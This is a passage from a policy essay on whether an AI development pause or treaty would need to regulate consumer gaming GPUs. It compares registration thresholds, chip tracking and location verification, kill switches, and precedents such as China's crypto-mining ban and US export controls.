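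The gamer's card would need nearly four years of continuous training to reach 10^22 FLOP. The larger fine-tuning job from the RTX 3090 example, with 14 billion parameters and a billion tokens, takes less than 1 per cent of that amount. Scher and colleagues would also ban some research into new training methods, however little computing it used, so a hobbyist could still break the treaty by doing that research.

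### Type, cluster size and memory

A rule based on chip type covers data-centre chips and exempts gaming cards, regardless of how many a person owns. Buyers can easily follow it because the seller knows which type a chip is. The difficulty is defining the types, and Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), leave open which chips should count as relevant to AI and whether consumer GPUs need a special exemption.

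In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, supporters of such a rule argued that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time and that this one could leave a wide margin. A sceptical reader answered that chipmakers would design a product just below the line, that this product would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that officials would then widen the rule until it covered almost every computer.

Precise technical definitions may not help. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, IAPS, a policy institute in Washington, advises American officials to keep the existing distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now. It argues that chip designers can get round nearly any exact specification, and its researchers knew of no proposed definition that was good enough.

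A rule based on cluster size covers any kind of chip once enough of them work together, so its reach depends on how it defines a cluster. The US order counted only machines in one data centre, so splitting a cluster equally between two buildings would have halved its size under the order. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together".

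That last condition matters most for volunteer pools, because home connections are far slower than 25 Gbit/s. Pluralis-8B had up to 60 contributed machines at a time, each with at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. That makes at least 1,440 gigabytes at the peak, which is over the treaty's limit even without Pluralis's own machines. The run also used about three times the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Nobody could put 60 scattered machines in a declared facility, so the run would have been illegal under the treaty, although every contributor could legally own their graphics card. Governments could therefore ban large volunteer training runs without registering anyone's gaming PC.

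The definition is too broad if read literally. If their graphics cards counted as AI chips, it could also cover Folding@home, which trains no language model, or an internet café with 161 gaming PCs. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip to a later annex, which could exempt such uses.

Memory limits restrict the size of the model a cluster can train. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes is enough for 80 billion parameters, and anyone training a larger model would have to split it across clusters joined by slow connections. Older chips often have a lot of memory for their speed, so a limit on speed alone would let their owners train larger models than the drafters intended. For gaming cards, too, the memory limit is stricter than the 16-bit speed limit. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could also cover memory bandwidth and the networking equipment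 inside servers. Networking separates industrial from personal hardware more clearly, because current gaming cards lack the fast direct links that join the chips in a data-centre server.

### Small clusters of data-centre chips

Small clusters of data-centre chips are neither personal nor industrial. They include the university's three servers, the company's one, and old server hardware that enthusiasts buy second-hand. Whether they would have to be registered depends on the exact limit. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has about 18 H100-equivalents and 1,440 gigabytes of memory, so every participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register under the draft treaty, but none would have had to under any of the higher limits in the table.

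Rahman (2026) estimates from simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that data-centre chips in clusters too small to require registration could together exceed existing training limits, though this would cost more than training in one place.

The same problem would affect a pause. A 99 per cent cut would leave at most about 420,000 H100-equivalents running. It would take about 26,000 clusters of 16 H100s to reach that total, but only 4,200 clusters at the limit in *A Narrow Path*, and little more than four at the limit in the US order. That order was meant to let the government know who had very large clusters, and its threshold would be useless for deciding what to switch off.

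Chips in small clusters also do much more useful work than the same number of gaming cards. The middle-case pool of 240,000 gamers does the useful work of about 250 H100s, which a few well-equipped university departments could own between them. An authority trying to reduce leakage would gain far more by finding those departments' servers than by searching homes.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that open methods such as satellite images can find most sites above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner is not trying to hide them. Smaller sites are harder to find because they look like ordinary commercial buildings and use similar amounts of power. The 10,000 figure rests mainly on one satellite study, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Four sites are weak evidence for an exact limit, and intelligence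 agencies may do better, but satellite images are unlikely to reveal a university server room.

Even when authorities know about these clusters, their owners would fare worse under a pause than under the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest moving some small clusters into larger data centres, where the owners could still use them remotely. During a pause those data centres would be off, so a laboratory that complied would lose its computing for a year or two. Owners would therefore have a reason to ask for exemptions or, if they are dishonest, to avoid registering. The treaty also allows 120 days for registration, which is a third of a one-year pause, so a register would have to exist before the emergency.

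### Controls that do not reach homes

Authorities can deal with small clusters in several ways without registering gaming cards. The most reliable is to record data-centre chips when they are made and sold. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), argue for tracking chips instead of data centres, because small groups of chips in different places could matter and their buildings would be hard to recognise. Tracking chips is practical because few companies make advanced ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make them in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in most data-centre AI chips, and that one company, TSMC, dominates the packaging that joins it to the processor.

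Current gaming cards use simpler packaging and a cheaper kind of memory, so a register based on high-bandwidth memory would leave them out without anyone having to decide who counts as a gamer. It would also miss some professional cards, including the L40S that many Pluralis-8B contributors used, so it would have to list those separately.

Sales records work less well for chips that people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of about 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million chips might still be missing, more than twice what a 99 per cent cut allows. Many of these chips may belong to small companies with nothing to hide. Still, a search for missing data-centre chips could find much more usable computing power than a search for gaming cards, even in the high case, where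 a pool of 2.4 million cards does the work of 5,900 H100s.

Scher and colleagues also propose that governments make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. An RTX 5090 counts as between a fifth and two-fifths of an H100, depending on the numerical precision used, so someone buying one card would not appear in the records. Someone buying three might, but would not have to do anything.

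Inspections can confirm that declared machines are off or doing permitted work. They are most useful where many chips are in one place, and none of these proposals calls for searching homes for graphics cards.

Whistleblower programmes could help find undeclared machines. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple and ready to use, but warn that their success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. They are therefore better suited to exposing large volunteer pools than small clusters. If one participant in 10,000 reported their project each year, a pool with 24,000 members would have a 9 per cent chance of going a year without a report, whereas a laboratory team of ten would have a 99.9 per cent chance. Rewards would presumably raise the reporting rate. But a volunteer may know the organisers only by their online names, while a member of the laboratory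 team knows where the servers are.

Rahman recommends whistleblowing and chip tracking too, along with forensic accounting and limits on the speed and memory of clusters. All could apply to organisations that buy data-centre chips without affecting gamers.

### Whether the limits would have to fall

The stronger argument for eventually covering home computers is that better algorithms let each chip do more. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the largest cluster that could safely go unregistered would shrink at the same rate. They expect that if this continued, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

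The time until a single gaming card exceeds the falling limit is

years = ln(16 ÷ 0.21) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

where 0.21 is the speed of an RTX 5090 in H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision.

| Algorithmic progress | Limit after two years (H100s) | Same limit in RTX 5090s | Time until one RTX 5090 exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 7.1 | 34 | 11 years |
| 3-fold a year | 1.8 | 8 | 4 years |
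| 6-fold a year | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 years |

In all three cases, a gamer with one card stays below the limit throughout a two-year pause. At the fastest rate, someone with three cards would exceed it, as would most small companies with an AI server. If 8-bit operations are counted, one RTX 5090 would exceed the limit after about two years at that rate. The calculation also assumes that 16 H100s is exactly the right limit today. But Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and deliberately set the training limit low to leave room for progress, so an authority might not have to lower the limits immediately.

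For a treaty meant to last decades, the problem is much more serious. This is why Scher and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, also want to restrict research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, far fewer than own gaming cards. But a research ban would limit what people may study and publish, and many would object to that at least as much as to registering a graphics card. Buterin's pause has no research ban, so algorithms would probably improve faster during it than under the treaty.

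A plan in *AI 2040*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, leaves consumer chips alone unless their production seems likely to roughly double, according to a reader's summary in the discussion of Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Governments might then cap production and let companies trade allowances, or require new designs that cannot train AI.

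This would catch the most worrying loophole, in which Nvidia responds to a pause by selling its best chips as gaming cards. At the average speed assumed earlier, 40 million new gaming cards a year add about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Diverting data-centre production to gaming cards would add another 4 million H100-equivalents, nearly quadrupling the total, and officials could see the diversion at the factories.

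Redesigned chips would meet more resistance. One Astral Codex Ten reader would rather have computers as slow as those of 10 or 20 years ago than ones with deliberately disabled functions. Another worried about having to register a powerful home workstation built from old server parts, which a rule based on chip type might well require. A third reported seeing some 250 posts on a related forum about whether the plan would stop people building gaming PCs, and only about one pointing out that it would not affect consumer graphics cards. These readers are unusually interested in the subject and don't represent the public, but their reaction suggests that an exemption for gamers would have to be explicit and prominent to reassure them.

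## Past attempts to restrict dispersed computing hardware

Several governments and one chipmaker have tried to restrict who could buy dispersed computing hardware or what people did with it, but no government has yet tried to control the gaming cards in its citizens' homes to slow AI.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China hosted about 46 per cent of the world's Bitcoin mining in April 2021. The authorities began closing mines that spring, and in September the state planning agency and ten other bodies issued a nationwide notice. According to China Justice Observer, it banned new mines, called for existing ones to close faster and forbade operators to disguise mining as data-centre work. The official reasons were high energy use, carbon emissions and little benefit to the economy. Few governments could put as much pressure on their own officials as China did. Xinhua's *China to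 tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that stopping new mines would count in assessments of how well local governments saved energy. Courts refused to enforce mining contracts, and the Communist Party expelled an official who had supported mining, as Forkast reported.

Miners responded by moving abroad or hiding. The best early data come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which used location records from mining pools, the services through which miners combine their work. By this measure, mining in China fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22 per cent of the world total in September. Miners could not have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The centre thinks many miners probably never stopped, and used foreign relay servers to disguise their location until they felt safer.

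| Date | China's share of Bitcoin mining | Speed in China (10^18 calculations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021, before the ban | 46% | About 70 |
| July and August 2021 | 0% reported | 0 reported |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | About 40 |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 |

The speed for April 2021 is a rough estimate that assumes the worldwide network was as fast then as in January. The last two rows come from two editions of *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Hashrate Index, 2025; Philpot, 2026). A company that sells services to miners publishes both, and its estimates may not be comparable with Cambridge's.

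On these figures, the ban had removed a little over half of China's mining by September 2021, far less than the 90 per cent cut that Buterin wants. The real reduction may have been smaller, because the Chinese total excludes miners who still hid behind foreign servers. The higher speeds of recent years partly reflect faster machines, so they do not show that China has more miners than before.

Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, from November 2025, describes China's share of Bitcoin mining as falling to zero and then gradually recovering. The Cambridge data make it more likely that much of the mining continued throughout, while investment in new machines collapsed. Canaan, a large manufacturer of mining machines, earned 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024. Because these are shares of worldwide revenue, the fall in Bitcoin's price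 in 2022 does not easily explain the difference. This suggests that a ban can discourage people from buying new equipment for roughly the length of a one- or two-year pause, but is much less effective at making them switch off what they already own.

Canaan told Reuters that developing, making and selling mining machines was legal in China. The state had banned their use but allowed their sale, so anyone willing to take the risk could still buy one.

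Evasion was easier and more profitable in mining than it would be in pooled AI training. A hidden mining machine earns money on its own and needs little network communication, whereas a gaming card in a training pool is useless without many others, and the finished model may never earn anything. The Chinese case is therefore poor evidence that millions of gamers would join an illegal training run.

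China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is better evidence about small industrial sites than about consumer hardware. According to Cambridge, miners escaped detection mainly by keeping their operations small and scattered and by using off-grid electricity. A source at a manufacturer told Reuters that mining returned partly because local governments had overinvested in data centres and had electricity and computing power to spare. During an AI pause, every region with a data centre would have idle equipment and the same temptation to use it.

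Renewed enforcement had some effect. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) reports that action in Xinjiang in December 2025 took about 13 per cent of capacity offline. From late 2025 to mid-2026, mining fell by about 21 per cent in China, compared with a worldwide fall of about 9 per cent that was caused mainly by low prices.

Other countries could absorb the miners who left China. The worldwide mining network lost much of its computing power by late June 2021 but had almost fully recovered by the end of the year. A pause in one country would probably send chips abroad in the same way, though data-centre chips need more elaborate buildings than mining machines do. If all the major countries took part, owners would have far fewer places to send their chips.

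Venezuela's government reaffirmed a total ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, yet Philpot estimates that mining there grew by 20 per cent in a quarter. This is probably because the state does most of the mining itself, while the police pursue private miners who draw power from the residential grid. A rule on personal GPUs could similarly make households give up their hardware while the state keeps its own.

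### Nvidia's limit on mining with gaming cards

In 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers could hardly find one. Nvidia began to sell cards that detected Ethereum mining and ran it at roughly half speed. Miners objected, but most gamers had no reason to, because their games ran as fast as before. Nvidia then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and programmers found ways around it on the others, so miners had their full speed back in little more than a year.

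A similar limit on AI training would be harder to design. Ethereum mining was a single, well-known calculation, while training consists mostly of the same multiplications that cards perform when they run a finished model or use AI to sharpen a game's graphics. A limit that slowed training would risk slowing these other uses too, which would give gamers a reason to help break it. The mining limit's failure is weaker evidence against Buterin's weekly signatures, which would not depend on identifying what a chip was calculating.

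### Export controls on gaming cards

The United States has restricted the sale of a gaming card because of its usefulness for AI. In October 2023 it tightened its controls on chip exports to China and included a limit on processing speed that applied even to chips not intended for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about 10 per cent over the limit, so the company needed a licence to sell it in China. By the end of the year, Nvidia had announced a version for Chinese buyers, the RTX 4090 D, with about a tenth fewer processing cores, which put it just below the limit.

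Reports from China described workshops that took RTX 4090s apart and moved the processors to new circuit boards, with coolers suited to crowded servers. Later versions had 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. Nobody has published a reliable count of these cards. They matter for a pause because they show that a workshop can overcome a gaming card's small memory. But the work requires specialised equipment and a supply of memory chips, so it suits a hidden server business better than thousands of volunteers.

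Gamers in most countries barely noticed the controls because they could still buy the card. Chinese gamers lost access to one expensive model but could buy another that was nearly as good. The controls applied to exporters, and no one had to search for cards that Chinese owners already had. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that people will tolerate a limit on new sales, but almost no evidence of how they would react to restrictions on their own computers.

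### The Chip Security Act and kill switches

Smuggling has led Congress to consider checking where exported chips are after sale. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for advanced chips before export, according to Legis1. A House committee approved it 42 to 0. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three permitted methods: facility inspections, statements by the companies that hold the chips, and location signals from the chips.

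The last method uses the time a message takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

A chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make it seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The method can therefore show that a chip is not in China without revealing its street address.

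The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that such checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. This is convincing for a chip in a company's data centre. But if the chip were in a home, the server would also receive the household's internet address, which the internet provider can usually match to a customer. Gamers' privacy would therefore depend on who ran the server and what records it kept.

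The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026. The day before, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip bill has a good chance of becoming law.

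The checks would apply only to chips that leave the United States, so an American who bought an RTX 5090 in a local shop would not have to do anything. The bill as introduced defined the chips it covers by existing export-control categories, which include the fastest gaming cards but not slower mid-range ones. Exported RTX 5090s could therefore need location checks unless the final text or the Commerce Department exempts them.

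The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to reporters. Still, on 30 November 2026 it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

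Nvidia has campaigned publicly mainly against kill switches, which the Chip Security Act's location checks do not require. The company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over suspected tracking functions in the H20 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia therefore had to reassure Chinese customers as well as persuade American politicians.

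Nvidia's main argument against building kill switches into chips is that anyone who found a flaw in one could disable every chip that contained it. Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and games consoles. The company compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip for which the government would have held spare keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it undermined users' trust. Nvidia also likens a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

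The comparison with the Clipper Chip only partly fits Buterin's proposal. His signatures would be public and the same for every machine, so nobody could use them to read an owner's data or shut down one chosen victim. But an attacker who prevented a single signatory from signing could stop all the hardware at once. Such an attack would shut down AI services if the scheme covered only industrial AI chips, and could also shut down scanners and hundreds of millions of personal computers if it covered every GPU. So Nvidia's argument is much stronger against a switch in consumer hardware than against one in data centres.

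### What polls have asked

Polls show broad support for slower AI development, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults. Fifty-one per cent supported a pause on AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. YouGov had found around 60 per cent support with other wordings, and Rethink Priorities suggested that its own more neutral question might explain the gap. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, and found that 72 per cent preferred to slow AI development down and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up.

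None of these questions mentioned a downside for the person answering. Gallup's finding on local data centres may reflect concerns about noise, water and electricity bills more than worries about AI. The closest evidence on monitoring is a Pew survey of 5,101 American adults in May 2023, in which 71 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about how the government uses the data it collects about them.

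None of these polls asked about personal GPUs, and no other published poll seems to have done so. A useful poll would describe a specific rule, such as registering a gaming card or letting an authority disable it for a year, and say what the owner would have to do. Without such a poll, claims about whether the public would accept these rules are guesses based on attitudes to other things.

### Privacy, ownership and the comparison with licences

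People open to controls on personal computers usually answer objections like Buterin's by pointing out that societies already license dangerous private goods, including cars, guns, explosives and powerful radio transmitters, and restrict how owners use them. British police normally visit an applicant's home before granting a gun licence, and most people there accept this.

However, a gun is dangerous in the hands of one owner, while one gaming card can contribute almost nothing to a frontier training run. Licensing each card would burden every owner to prevent something that only a very large group could do. Gun licensing is a much better comparison for data-centre servers, which have fewer owners and can each do far more.

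The comparison would be stronger if a model that runs on one card could help someone kill large numbers of people. However, many people could also run such a model slowly on an ordinary processor, which a card licence would not cover.

Enforcement would also catch many innocent people. Suppose investigators had software that recognised pooled training in internet traffic, detected every participant and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of other owners. If each of the world's 240 million gaming cards had a different owner and 240,000 of them belonged to a pool, as in the middle case, the software would wrongly flag about 2.4 million people. Ten out of eleven investigations would be mistakes, and each might involve searching somebody's computer.

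Registers of private goods can be expensive even when the goods are easy to recognise. Canada expected its register of rifles and shotguns to cost about C$2 million after fees. The wider firearms programme cost around C$1 billion within a decade, and Parliament abolished the rifle and shotgun register in 2012. A GPU register would have to cover many times more objects, which owners often replace, resell or take apart.

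The risk of abuse depends on what the authority can do. A sales record shows only that somebody bought a card. Software that checks for forbidden training has to monitor what the computer is doing, and a government could use the same access to look for banned books or political opponents. If it also had a remote switch, it could use it to silence those opponents. Independent courts and public audits would reduce these risks, but an AI pause would also have to work in countries that have neither.

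### Sale or use, one year or permanent

Controls on sales take effect much more slowly than controls on use. Gamers replace about a sixth of their cards each year, so a rule about new cards would leave five-sixths of the cards in use unaffected after a one-year pause, and two-thirds after two years. The rule could still stop Nvidia from selling its best chips as gaming cards. If it were permanent, it would eventually cover nearly every card without anyone having to enter a home.

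A law against training AI models on pooled computers without approval could take effect on the first day of an emergency. The police could concentrate on organisers, and courts could refuse to enforce contracts to pay contributors, as Chinese courts did with cryptocurrency mining. Small groups of gamers would probably escape enforcement, but they could not train a large model.

People may accept stricter limits for a year than they would indefinitely, provided they believe the limits will be lifted. A ban on pooled training can have an expiry date, after which the same computers can resume that work. A kill switch in a gaming card would last as long as the card, typically about six years, and a later government could use it for another purpose.
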